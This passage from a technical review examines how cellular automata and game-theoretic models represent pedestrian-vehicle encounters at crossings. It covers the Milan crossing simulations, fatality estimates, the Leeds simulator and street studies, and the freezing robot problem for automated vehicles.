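M is the pedestrian's own preference for that direction. S is the static floor field, a fixed value that makes some cells, such as those nearer an exit, more attractive than others. D is the dynamic floor field, a virtual trail that pedestrians leave and others tend to follow, which spreads and fades over time. The occupation number n is 1 if the cell is occupied and 0 if it is empty, and N scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

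For example, suppose M × D × S is 6 for the cell straight ahead, 2 for each of the two cells diagonally ahead, and zero for the rest. The pedestrian goes straight ahead with a probability of 60% and takes each diagonal with a probability of 20%. If somebody is standing in the cell straight ahead, that cell is excluded and each diagonal has a probability of 50%. When two people choose the same cell, a random draw decides who moves there, and the other stays in place.

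The model uses floor fields instead of foresight. Pedestrians look no further than the next cell, yet opposing streams still form lanes and take turns at doors, as they do in Helbing and Molnár's simulations. The rule doesn't make pedestrians look for a car 20 metres away, so a crossing model needs a separate rule for the decision at the kerb.

### One update at a crossing

Suppose a zebra crossing occupies cell 10 of a lane divided into 7.5-metre cells, and each update lasts one second. A car in cell 5 is moving at 1 cell per second (27 km/h), and its maximum speed is 2 cells per second. A pedestrian at the kerb needs three seconds to cross and starts crossing if the car is more than three seconds away. The driver stops for people on the crossing but not for people at the kerb.

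The car accelerates to 2. There are four empty cells before the crossing, so it does not need to brake. Assuming the random draw does not slow it, the car moves to cell 7.

Whether the pedestrian steps out depends on the update order, even if she and the driver follow the same rules. In a parallel update, she decides from the state at the start of the time step, when the car is 5 cells away and moving at 1 cell per second. It would reach her in 5 seconds, so she steps out. If the car moves before she decides, she sees it 3 cells away and moving at 2 cells per second. It would reach her in 1.5 seconds, so she waits.

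If the pedestrian steps out, the car moves to cell 9 in the next second and then stops. It goes from 54 km/h to zero in one second, which requires about one and a half times the maximum braking of a good car on a dry road. Because the rule doesn't limit braking, a pedestrian model that relies on it will make late crossings look safer than they are.

### What the grid fixes in advance

Cell size and time step determine how fast simulated pedestrians walk. A cell 0.4 metres wide is roughly the space one person takes up in a dense crowd. A pedestrian who moves one cell every 0.3 seconds walks at 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 metres per second, which is close to the real average. But pedestrians can only walk at that speed or stand still, so the model cannot represent an older person who walks at 1.05 metres per second.

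One remedy is to add random pauses. Feliciani, Crociani and colleagues (2017), in *A simulation model for unsignalized pedestrian crosswalks based on evidence*, use a step of 0.1 seconds and let a pedestrian move in each step with probability

μ = desired speed × time step / cell size.

For a pedestrian who walks at 1.30 metres per second, μ is 0.325. This gives the right average speed, but her progress is erratic. She takes 3.7 seconds on average to cross a lane 4.8 metres (12 cells) wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 seconds from the random draws alone. Feliciani and colleagues therefore track her recent average speed and force a step when she falls too far behind, or a pause when she gets too far ahead.

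Another remedy is a finer grid. Kirchner, Klüpfel and colleagues (2004), in *Discretisation effects and the influence of walking speed in cellular automata models*, halved the cell width to 0.2 metres, so that each person filled four cells and the time step fell to 0.15 seconds. On the finer grid, two people could permanently block each other in a doorway 40 centimetres wide, which could not happen on the coarse grid. The flow along a corridor also peaked at a higher density, further from the value measured in real crowds.

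Kirchner and colleagues also let people move several cells in one step, so two paths can cross within a step. They tested four rules for handling this, ranging from letting people jump over each other to closing every cell that somebody had already passed through. With four cells per step, the rules produced clearly different flows. Three cells per step, with conflicts settled after each cell, matched real crowds best. A designer who picks one of these rules for convenience is therefore also assuming something about how people behave.

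Car grids have the same problem on a larger scale. With 7.5-metre cells and one-second steps, a car can drive at 27 or 54 km/h but not at 40, and it cannot creep towards a crossing. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *A cellular automata approach for modelling pedestrian-vehicle mixed traffic flow*. They put cars and people on one grid of 0.4-metre cells, where a car covers 5 by 12 cells and changes speed in increments of 1.44 km/h.

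### A crossing in Milan

Feliciani and colleagues model cars without a grid. Their model reproduces the unsignalised crossing on Via Padova in Milan where Gorrini and colleagues measured walking speeds. A 75-minute video showed 1,379 vehicles and 585 pedestrians, and the detailed analysis of decisions covered 50 of those pedestrians. People typically slowed from 1.28 to 0.94 metres per second over the last 3 metres before the kerb while they judged the traffic, then sped up to cross.

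In the simulation, pedestrians move on 0.4-metre cells and cars move continuously. The cars follow a version of the Gipps model, in which a driver goes no faster than the speed from which he could still stop behind the vehicle ahead. The original version has a time step as long as a driver's reaction time, about a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in that time and could pass right over a crossing 3.6 metres wide between two updates. To use steps of 0.1 seconds, Feliciani and colleagues instead shorten the gap that the driver reacts to:

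effective gap = real gap − reaction time × speed.

With a reaction time of 1.1 seconds and a speed of 35 km/h, a driver 25 metres from an obstacle behaves as if the obstacle were about 14 metres away.

Each update then runs as follows:

1. The program gives every car a new speed and position. The first car in a queue brakes for a pedestrian waiting on its side if its driver is one of the 50% who give way and if it can still stop in time.
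2. Each pedestrian at the kerb checks the near lane only. If it is safe, she reserves a cell on the crossing.
3. If several people have reserved the same cell, a draw picks one of them.
4. The winners move. A pedestrian who reaches the middle of the road repeats the check for the far lane, and can wait there on a strip that the real street does not have.

Feliciani and colleagues tried two definitions of a safe lane. Under the braking rule, a pedestrian crosses if the approaching car can stop. Under the gap rule, each pedestrian has a minimum time gap, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4.0 seconds for adults and 4.5 seconds for older people, based on the gaps pedestrians accepted in the video. They ran the simulation 100 times with each rule and compared the average delays with the measured ones.

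| | Video | Braking rule | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per vehicle | 3.20 s | 3.96 s | 6.81 s |
| Delay per pedestrian | 1.29 s | 1.28 s | 5.86 s |
| Vehicles per hour | 1,139 | 1,013 | 950 |

Surprisingly, the rule built on measured gaps did much worse. Feliciani and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution has the wrong shape. A more basic problem is probably that an accepted gap can be longer than the shortest one the pedestrian would have accepted. Someone who would have crossed at 3 seconds but met a gap of 6 seconds is recorded as a 6. Using accepted gaps as minimum gaps therefore makes the simulated pedestrians too cautious, and they wait too long.

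The braking rule's success also needs careful interpretation. With the model's reaction time and maximum braking of 9 m/s², a car travelling at 35 km/h can stop in about 16 metres. A simulated pedestrian may therefore step out when the car is only 1.6 seconds away, but Tian and colleagues' participants seldom accepted even 2-second gaps in front of cars that never yielded. Many drivers in Milan did yield, so the two results don't directly conflict. However, a model can reproduce average delays even if its individual decisions are wrong. The test also used the same street and hour that supplied most of the model's parameters.

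Both rules are still accurate enough for their intended use, which is to help a city decide whether a crossing needs a traffic light. Traffic engineers grade crossings from A to F by delay, and an A means less than 5 seconds per vehicle and less than 10 per pedestrian. The braking rule gave the correct grade for both groups, and the gap rule was off by one grade for vehicles.

### From delays to deaths

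The 2017 model has no collisions. Feliciani, Gorrini and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration and validation of a simulation model for predicting pedestrian fatalities*, added them by making a small share of people distracted. A distracted pedestrian crosses without checking the traffic, and a distracted driver does not brake even for somebody on the crossing. A collision occurs when a car overlaps a pedestrian's cell, and the probability of death depends on the speed v in km/h:

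P(death) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − bv)).

For adults, a is 8.87 and b is 0.13, and for elderly people they are 9.73 and 0.20. At 50 km/h, these values give a risk of about 9% for adults and 57% for elderly people. The underlying crash data date from the 1970s, so the risk in a collision with a modern car may be different.

Nobody can measure distraction in the model's sense. Field studies find that 2% to 3% of pedestrians are distracted, but with 2.5% of pedestrians and drivers distracted, the simulation produced between a few deaths a week and almost one an hour at the crossing, depending on traffic. Feliciani and colleagues therefore estimated the share of distracted people from crash records. In 2016, six crashes involved pedestrians at the 40 unsignalised crossings on the main stretch of Via Padova, or 0.15 per crossing per year. To match this rate, the share had to be 10 to the power of −6.1,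 or about one in 1.3 million.

The fitted value is some 30,000 times lower than the observed share, largely because the model leaves out emergency manoeuvres. Pedestrians looking at their phones still hear a horn and jump back, and drivers brake late or swerve. Because the fitted value already accounts for the crashes that human drivers avoid at the last moment, setting driver distraction to zero in the model cannot show the benefit of automated emergency braking.

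Matching the crash rate does not test the model, because simulated collisions rise in proportion to distraction, so some level of distraction will fit almost any crash rate. Six crashes is also a small sample, and a street with the same underlying risk could easily have had two or twelve by chance. The estimate of deaths is even weaker. At a distraction level of one in a million, 20 simulated years produced four collisions, with an average risk of death of 0.7%. A level of one in 100,000 produced 42 collisions, with an average risk of 3.7%.

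The comparisons between traffic conditions are more useful because they should depend little on the exact level of distraction. Simulated deaths were most frequent at about 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Denser traffic led to more collisions, but at lower speeds. Distracted drivers caused about three times as many deaths as distracted pedestrians.

### When crossing pedestrians slow traffic

Zhao, Yang and Chen (2016), in *Cellular automata model for urban road traffic flow considering pedestrian crossing street*, simulated a two-lane road with an unsignalised crossing and another where people crossed anywhere. Pedestrians had little effect on traffic below about 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane, but speed and flow fell markedly above about 60, especially at the crossing. Via Padova had about 16 vehicles per kilometre of lane during the video, which fits with its short delays.

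Li, Yan and colleagues simulated a crossing with a traffic light at a junction, where turning cars can meet pedestrians who have a green light. They counted a conflict whenever a car had to stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. As the number of pedestrians increased, the frequency of conflicts rose and then fell, because a dense stream of people leaves no gap for cars to drive through. The number of people who got across during a green phase also rose and then fell, as opposing streams obstructed each other. Longer green phases led to more conflicts, while the width of the crossing made no significant difference.

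*A cellular automaton simulation model for pedestrian and vehicle interaction behaviors* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2016) models unsignalised mid-block crossings, with 0.4-metre cells for people and 7.5-metre cells for vehicles. They calibrated the model with detailed field observations, then tested whether it could predict encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, the share of drivers who yield, and pedestrian delay. Including the yielding rate makes this a more demanding test than delay alone, because the Milan model takes the share of drivers willing to give way as an input. Lu and colleagues recommend their model for comparing policies and engineering measures at existing crossings.

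### Why these models seldom run on board

Cellular automata are attractive mainly because they are fast. *Cellular Automaton Approach to Pedestrian Dynamics* points out that computers can process them very quickly because each pedestrian reacts only to nearby cells. Feliciani and colleagues simulated 90 years of traffic at their crossing in under three days on a four-core desktop processor. This speed is useful for comparing road layouts or vehicle fleets, which requires thousands of encounters and mostly concerns averages.

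A vehicle approaching one pedestrian needs more detail about her movement. If she slows down in the last few metres before the kerb, this could indicate that she is still deciding whether to cross, but Feliciani and colleagues found that their grid could not reproduce such quick changes of speed accurately. They also warn that their model may be less accurate where many drivers refuse to give way or where much of the traffic has two wheels, and a car driving across a city will encounter both conditions.

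The most serious difficulty is that the modeller has to decide in advance how to settle who goes first in a conflict, and modellers do this differently. In the Milan model, cars move first, so pedestrians know what each driver has just done. Wang, Lv and colleagues update the pedestrian first, on the grounds that drivers give way. Li, Yan and colleagues choose at random with equal odds when a car and a person are heading for the same cell, and Wu and colleagues (2019) ran a game between driver and pedestrian inside a cellular automaton. Calibration can make up for an arbitrary rule when an engineer is studying average delay, but a vehicle's planner needs to predict who goes first, and a random choice gives the same odds whether the car is braking or speeding up.

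### Mixing automated and human-driven cars

Simulation is one of the few ways to study streets where automated cars are common before such streets exist. In *Modeling pedestrian-vehicle interactions at unsignalized mid-block crosswalk under automated vehicle mixed traffic*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an agent-based model. Each road user in such a model follows individual rules, as in a cellular automaton, but the model need not have a grid. They calibrated some of its behavioural parameters at two sites in Nanjing, then validated it by comparing simulated waiting times and post-encroachment times with recorded ones. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, so it measures how narrowly people and cars miss each other, which average delays do not.

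When there were few automated cars, they had little effect on safety or efficiency. Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared a conservative yielding strategy with one in which the automated car negotiates with pedestrians. The conservative cars were safer for pedestrians but did less for traffic efficiency. The results also depended on the proportions of pedestrians who were familiar with automated cars and who tended to take risks. Both proportions could change once people learn how the cars behave, so a forecast for a street full of automated cars is less certain than one for the first few.

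## One-shot games between pedestrian and driver

Game theory derives who goes first from what each side wants and expects the other to do, rather than from an arbitrary rule. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. In a one-shot game, the players choose only once, so the model treats the whole approach to the crossing as one decision. Real people can change their minds on the way, which the repeated game underlying *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) allows.

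### A crossing as a two-by-two game

Suppose a pedestrian and a driver can each go or yield, with payoffs measured in seconds lost. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes loses nothing and the one who yields loses 2 seconds. If both yield, they hesitate and lose 3 seconds each. If both go, they crash, which is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds. Each cell below gives the pedestrian's loss and then the driver's.

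| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Pedestrian yields | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of this game, the pedestrian goes and the driver yields. If the pedestrian yielded instead, she would lose 3 seconds rather than none, and if the driver went instead, he would lose 100 rather than 2. By the same reasoning, there is another equilibrium in which the driver goes and the pedestrian yields. Nothing in the game favours one equilibrium over the other, so a vehicle can't predict from the game alone who will go first.

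There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The pedestrian is only willing to choose at random if going and yielding cost her the same on average. If the driver goes with probability q, this requires

100q = 2q + 3(1 − q), so q = 3/101, or about 3%.

The payoffs are symmetric, so the pedestrian also goes with a probability of 3%. Both players yield in 94% of encounters, and they crash in about one in 1,130. Each loses 2.97 seconds on average, more than the player who yields loses in either of the other equilibria.

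Modellers often use the mixed equilibrium because it gives a probability they can compare with the share of people who cross. But it predicts far too many crashes. If each of the 585 pedestrians in Feliciani and colleagues' 75-minute video had played this game once, there would have been a crash about every two and a half hours, whereas the crossings on that street averaged 0.15 crashes a year.

Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 seconds reduces each player's probability of going to 3/1001, or 0.3%. The probability of a crash falls about a hundredfold, to one in 111,000, but both players yield in 99.4% of encounters. With these payoffs, the mixed equilibrium avoids frequent crashes only by producing almost constant deadlock.

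A mixed equilibrium is also odd in that each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose engineers program an automated car to treat a crash as a loss of 1,000 seconds, while the pedestrian still values it at 100. The car still goes with a probability of 3%, because that makes the pedestrian indifferent between going and yielding. The pedestrian's probability of going falls from 3% to 0.3%. In equilibrium, then, making the car more careful doesn't change its behaviour but makes the pedestrian more timid. One would expect a more careful car to yield more often, and pedestrians to become bolder once they noticed.

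### Payoffs from time and risk

The costs in this example are invented. Wu and colleagues (2019), who ran their game inside a cellular automaton, built the payoffs from quantities that a camera can measure. Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, uses a slightly modified version with these terms:

- k is the perceived risk, equal to 1/TTA.
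- t_v is the time the vehicle needs to reach the crossing, and t_p is the time the pedestrian needs to cross.
- a is the weight of time relative to risk, which depends on how long the pedestrian has waited.
- c increases the loss of time when both go and have to avoid each other.

Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff and then the driver's. Here, higher numbers are better.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
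|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −k − a·c·t_p, −k − a·c·t_v | k + a·t_p, k − a·t_v |
| Pedestrian yields | k − a·t_p, k + a·t_v | k − a·t_p, k − a·t_v |

In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian goes with probability

P = 2a·t_v / (2k + (1 + c)·a·t_v).

With a = 0.1 and c = 1.5, and assuming t_v equals TTA, the formula gives a crossing probability of 27% for a gap of 2 seconds, 53% for 4 seconds and 65% for 6 seconds. The probability rises with the gap, as it should. But because the formula bases the pedestrian's choice on the driver's payoffs, it leaves out her own crossing time and gives the same probability whether she needs 3 seconds to cross or 6.

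The odds of going also rise too gently with the gap to describe individuals. When c is 1, the odds are a × t_v × TTA, so lengthening a gap from 3 to 5 seconds multiplies them by about 2.8, whatever the value of a. A larger c makes the rise smaller. Tian and colleagues estimated that each extra second multiplies an individual's odds by about 25. The cars in their study never yielded, which probably made the choice more clear-cut, but the difference is still very large.

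### Letting one player move first

A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, removes the ambiguity by having one player choose first and the other respond after seeing that choice. Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. When the pedestrian leads in the two-by-two example, the driver will yield if she steps out, because a 2-second delay is better than a crash, and will go if she stays at the kerb. Knowing this, she steps out. If the driver leads, he goes and she waits.

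*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) describes how Bjørnskau applied this idea to cyclists at zebra crossings in Norway. The rules require drivers to stop only for cyclists who get off and walk. But if the cyclist moves first, the only stable outcome is that she rides across and the driver yields. Johora and Müller's model of shared spaces also uses a Stackelberg game. As Camara and colleagues describe it, the pedestrian can continue, slow down or turn aside, and the car can continue or slow down.

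Leader-follower games give a single answer, but the modeller has to decide who leads. Leading works only if the follower notices the move and can still respond, so a pedestrian cannot force a car to yield when the car is too close to stop.

Michieli and Badia include this limit in an entry game, named after models in which a firm decides whether to enter a market. The pedestrian first decides whether to cross or stay out, and the car then decides whether to brake. She needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide. The car brakes at 2.5 m/s², and its arrival time with and without braking determines the outcome:

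- If she can clear the lane before the car arrives at its present speed, she crosses and the car keeps going.
- If she can clear it only if the car brakes, she crosses and the car brakes.
- If she cannot clear it even then, she stays out.

If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is more than about 26.8 metres away, the pedestrian can cross without affecting it. Between 17.8 and 26.8 metres, she crosses and the car brakes. With a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the lower limit rises to about 25 metres, so she can rarely make the driver brake.

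The entry game is a useful account of what is physically possible, but it predicts people's behavior poorly. It predicts that every pedestrian will step out in front of an automated car 1.8 seconds away, yet participants in Tian and colleagues' study, where the cars never yielded, rarely accepted gaps of even 2 seconds. The pedestrian in the game is certain that the car will brake, whereas a real pedestrian has to guess, which is much of what makes the crossing problem difficult.

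Michieli and Badia simulated what happens when a pedestrian misjudges a driver's reaction time. Drivers' reaction times varied, while pedestrians assumed an average of about one second. Pedestrians underestimated the reaction time in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% ended in a crash. Pedestrians also crossed more often in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, partly because the simulations assumed average speeds of 30 km/h for automated cars and 50 km/h for human-driven ones.

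Penalties can also remove the ambiguity, even if both players move at once. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyses a game in which the car has right of way and the pedestrian worries about being caught jaywalking. There is always an equilibrium in which the car keeps its speed and she waits. If her worry is moderate, there is also a second equilibrium, in which she crosses half the time and the car slows down three quarters of the time. She then crosses in front of a car that doesn't slow down in one encounter out of eight. If her worry is stronger, only the first equilibrium remains.

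### An experiment with 32 pairs

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested whether people's choices match the mixed equilibrium. They reused the data from *Who goes first?*, the linked-simulator study in which 32 pairs each completed 40 trials, half at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one.

At the start of each trial, a bus stop hid the approaching car from the pedestrian. She heard a tone when the car's TTA was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds and stepped to the kerb, which took about a second. From then on, she and the driver could see each other, and either could go first. Every combination of crossing type and TTA came up four times. The researchers told both participants to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe, and reminded drivers that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings.

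People differed greatly. At the zebra crossing, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first in every trial. At the unmarked one, three never did.

The researchers compared a logit model, based on TTA and waiting time, with four game models. The game models combined two sets of payoffs with two methods of solving the game. One set of payoffs was Wu and colleagues'. The other was their own revision, which made these changes:

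- A player who yields to the other no longer has a risk term in the payoff.
- A player without right of way faces a greater risk when going. This distinguishes zebra crossings from unmarked ones.
- A player who yields loses both the car's arrival time and the pedestrian's crossing time.
- If both yield, each loses their own passing time, multiplied by a factor of at least 1.
- A pedestrian who goes first gains the car's arrival time instead of her own crossing time.

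The first method for solving the game was the mixed Nash equilibrium. The second came from behavioural game theory, which models how people reason in games, including their mistakes.

### Deliberation by dual accumulation

The behavioural method comes from *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019). In this model, a player builds up a preference for each of her own actions and, at the same time, a belief about what the other player will do. An earlier version, presented in *A Cognitive Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making*, reproduced people's typical departures from Nash equilibrium in such games.

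In the form that Kalantari and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Going and yielding start with equal values for both players, so each player has a 50% probability of going.
2. At each step, the value V of an action becomes γ × V + (1 − γ) × E. Here E is the average payoff of the action, given the other player's current probabilities, and γ is the weight of the old value.
3. The new values give new probabilities: P(go) = exp(λV_go) / (exp(λV_go) + exp(λV_yield)). A high λ means that players nearly always choose the better action, and a low λ makes their choices more random.
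4. The process repeats until the probabilities change by less than 0.001 per step.

To see the difference from the mixed equilibrium, take the two-by-two game from the start of this section, but suppose the driver's penalty for a crash is 200 seconds because he would also be blamed. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. After the first step, the pedestrian's probability of going is below 1% and the driver's is below 0.01%. Because the driver is now almost certain to yield, going becomes more attractive to the pedestrian. Her probability climbs to 50% after ten steps and levels off at 95%, while his stays close to zero.

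In the mixed Nash equilibrium of the same game, the pedestrian goes with a probability of only 1.5%, half what it was before the driver's potential loss increased. The dual accumulator gives a more sensible result because the pedestrian's probability of going depends on her own payoffs and on what she expects the driver to do.

It still uses a form of equilibrium. Once the values stop changing, each equals the average payoff of its action given the other player's probabilities. The players are then in a logit quantal response equilibrium, where they make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would lower their payoff more. Some pedestrian models learned by reinforcement learning also use this equilibrium.

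### What the comparison found

Kalantari and colleagues' behavioural model with the revised payoffs predicted best. They report that its root mean squared error was 70% lower than that of the Nash model based on Wu and colleagues' payoffs at the zebra crossing, and 67% lower at the unmarked one. This error measures the gap between the predicted probability that the pedestrian goes first and the observed share, with extra weight on large gaps. The logit model came second, ahead of both Nash models.

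The table gives the figures from Kalantari's thesis, which covers the same experiment. They correspond to somewhat smaller reductions, of 66% and 59%. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) combines how well a model fits with a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better.

| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 | 1,541 |
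| Logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 | 1,544 |
| Wu payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 | 1,667 |
| Wu payoffs, Nash | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 | 1,778 |
| Revised payoffs, Nash | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 | 2,810 |

The best and worst models both used the revised payoffs. Combining these payoffs with the Nash equilibrium gave an error of 0.568 at the unmarked crossing, whereas always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.5.

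The odd property of mixed equilibria probably explains this failure. At an unmarked crossing, the revised payoffs make going first more attractive to the driver, who has right of way. To keep the driver indifferent between going and yielding, the pedestrian has to go more often. For example, take a TTA of 5 seconds, a crossing time of 3.5 seconds and parameters within the ranges the researchers allowed (a = 0.3, c = 1.8 and 1.2 for both new multipliers). The equilibrium formula gives the pedestrian a 94% probability of going at the zebra crossing and 96% at the unmarked one. Real pedestrians went first much less often at the unmarked crossing.

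Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users cannot be expected to play the Nash equilibrium. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the mixed equilibrium describes behaviour poorly under either of these two sets of payoffs. It did not test the equilibria in which one side always goes and the other always yields. These could describe many encounters at a zebra crossing quite well, since the pedestrian usually went first there.

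The behavioural model also had more freedom to fit the data than the Nash model. For the revised payoffs, the researchers let the weight a range from 0.1 to 0.99 in the behavioural model but only from 0.2 to 0.5 in the Nash model, because other values could produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. In a two-by-two game, such a probability means that one player has an action that is better whatever the other does. The researchers should have kept those values of a and predicted that action.

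### No held-out trials

The more serious problem is that Kalantari and colleagues did not test the models on trials left out of the fitting. They fitted most parameters separately to each pair. The best model has 162 parameters for 1,280 trials, or about five for each pair's 40 yes-or-no outcomes. A model with that many parameters can fit chance events in the sample, such as a pedestrian happening to wait at one of the longer gaps.

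The criteria that penalise extra parameters differ on how much better the behavioural model is than the logit model. By BIC, the two are almost equal, at 1,541 for the behavioural model and 1,544 for the logit. The Akaike information criterion, which has a milder penalty, clearly favours the behavioural model, by 706 to 885. Neither criterion replaces a test on new trials, which the researchers could have run by fitting the models to each pair's first 20 trials and predicting the other 20.

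The fitted values are also a reason for caution. Several lay at the edge of their permitted range, and pairs with a high a tended to have a low c, so the data may not separate a from c well.

Golman and colleagues compared the dual accumulator with four other behavioural models on economic games, and it made the best predictions for data left out of the fitting. This is evidence for the general method, but not for these payoffs or for applying the method to road crossing.

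Kalantari and colleagues also report that the model can predict which encounters take longest to resolve, because it takes more steps when the choice is difficult. However, the number of steps had a correlation of only 0.21 with the time until the pedestrian set off, and the model performed poorly for times between 1 and 2 seconds, the range that contained most of them. The model also keeps the car's distance and speed fixed throughout the deliberation, so its steps don't correspond to moments in the real encounter, and the pedestrian cannot notice halfway through that the driver has begun to brake.

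### The same models on real streets

Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, applied slightly modified versions of the five models to real traffic. Sensors recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each. One was an ordinary two-lane crossing, and the other was staggered, with a central refuge, so people crossed one lane at a time. After checking the video, the researchers kept 562 encounters, excluding groups of three or more pedestrians and cases in which the pedestrian showed no sign of reacting to the car.

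On the street, as in the simulator, pedestrians went first more often when the time gap was longer. The pattern at the staggered crossing was also similar in both settings. Drivers who yielded lost an average of 2.6 seconds on the street and 4.5 seconds in the simulator, perhaps because the instruction to hurry made participants more competitive.

The differences between the models shrank. The behavioural model with revised payoffs was still the best on the pooled data, but only the Nash model with the same payoffs was clearly worse than the rest. In Kalantari's thesis, which analyses the same encounters, the errors for individual outcomes were 0.36 for this Nash model and 0.30 to 0.31 for the other four. The baseline from the simulator study, which combines Wu and colleagues' payoffs with the Nash equilibrium, did about as well as the logit model.

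Kalantari and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to how they fitted the models. The street data contained only one encounter per person, so they fitted each model to the whole population, with two to four parameters. They consider the simulator study the better test because it could capture differences between people. But the behavioural model's large lead in the simulator may also have come partly from fitting each pair so flexibly. The published comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

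The population result matters more for a vehicle because it usually has only a few seconds to predict what a pedestrian it has never seen will do. It cannot first observe her crossing 40 times to estimate her personal payoffs.

In his thesis, Kalantari also tested the models on new data. He used the parameters fitted to the 32 simulator pairs to predict the 562 street encounters, and averaged the predictions. None of the models predicted the street outcomes well, although the behavioural model with revised payoffs and the Nash model with Wu and colleagues' payoffs did slightly better than the others.

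This was a hard test because conditions on the street and in the simulator differed. Pedestrians on the street were already walking towards the crossing when the measured encounter began, whereas those in the simulator had just stepped to the kerb. Lanes at the staggered crossings were also 2.5 metres wide on the street but 4.55 metres wide in the simulator. Even so, both studies took place in the same city, so an engineer should not expect payoffs fitted in a laboratory to work on the road without recalibration.

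### Several pedestrians and cars

These games have two players, but a busy crossing may have three cars and five pedestrians, and a game with all eight is hard to solve. In an equilibrium, a player with two actions can always go, always yield or mix the two. A program that searches for the best equilibrium by checking every combination must therefore examine 3 × 3 = 9 cases for two players and 3⁸ = 6,561 for eight. If players can also slow down without stopping, each has seven possibilities instead of three, and eight players have almost 5.8 million combinations. *Expectation vs. Reality* concludes that this kind of search is efficient only for small games.

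Pavelko, Skugor and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theory-Based Modeling of Multi-Vehicle and Multi-Pedestrian Interactions*, split the large game into two-player games. Their original two-player model estimates the probability of each action the other side might take, then uses these probabilities to choose between crossing and yielding. They apply it, with unchanged parameters, to every pair of one vehicle and one pedestrian, so three cars and five pedestrians make 15 pairs. Each player then has several preliminary decisions and bases its final decision on either the most critical one or all of them. The paper compares these variants in large-scale simulations with different numbers of road users and lanes.

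Treating connected decisions separately saves computation but can give misleading predictions. Suppose two pedestrians are waiting side by side, and the model gives each a 30% chance of stepping out in front of a car. If their choices are independent, both step out in 9% of cases. But if the second follows whenever the first has made the car stop, both cross in at least 30% of cases. A car that relies on the separate predictions could start moving again too early.

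The outcome also depends on the rule for combining the decisions. A pedestrian on a two-lane road may have time to cross in front of the car in the near lane but not the one in the far lane. If she considers only the nearer car because it seems more critical, she can end up standing in the middle of the road.

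## Sequential Chicken and the vehicle that always yields

One-shot games describe a single encounter, but pedestrians meet automated vehicles many times. If the vehicles stop whenever somebody is in their way, pedestrians may learn that they can always go first. Sequential Chicken is a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle repeatedly choose their speeds as they approach each other. Its developers propose it as a way to keep pedestrians from exploiting cautious vehicles.

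### Why caution might invite exploitation

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, to analyse how pedestrians would treat automated cars. An earlier summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), notes that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car that reliably stops removes this danger, so people can cross "with impunity" as long as it has room to brake. In the one-shot game, this is the equilibrium in which the pedestrian always goes and the car always yields.

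How much this delays the car depends on how many people are crossing. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds in which nobody steps out, and pedestrians arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. Its average wait is then

(exp(4λ) − 1)/λ − 4 seconds.

At the Milan crossing that Feliciani and colleagues studied, where 585 people crossed in 75 minutes, the wait would be only about 1.2 seconds. It would rise to 9 seconds with one pedestrian every 2 seconds, and to 50 seconds with one every second. A car that always yields could therefore get through most streets with little delay but come to a standstill on the busiest ones. If people also began to cross anywhere along the road, as Millard-Ball expects, the delays would add up.

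### The original freezing robot problem

Many researchers call this standstill the freezing robot problem, but the term originally described a different problem with robots that move through crowds, discussed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). When a planner forecasts each person's path separately, its forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. If a pedestrian's velocity is known only to within 0.5 metres per second in any direction, after 4 seconds she could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres across. A few such circles block a whole corridor, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

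Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has "little to do" with the problem, which implies that better forecasts alone would not solve it. In his doctoral thesis at Caltech, Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although they would move apart to let the robot through. He therefore models people and the robot as making room for each other. In a field trial of 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner.

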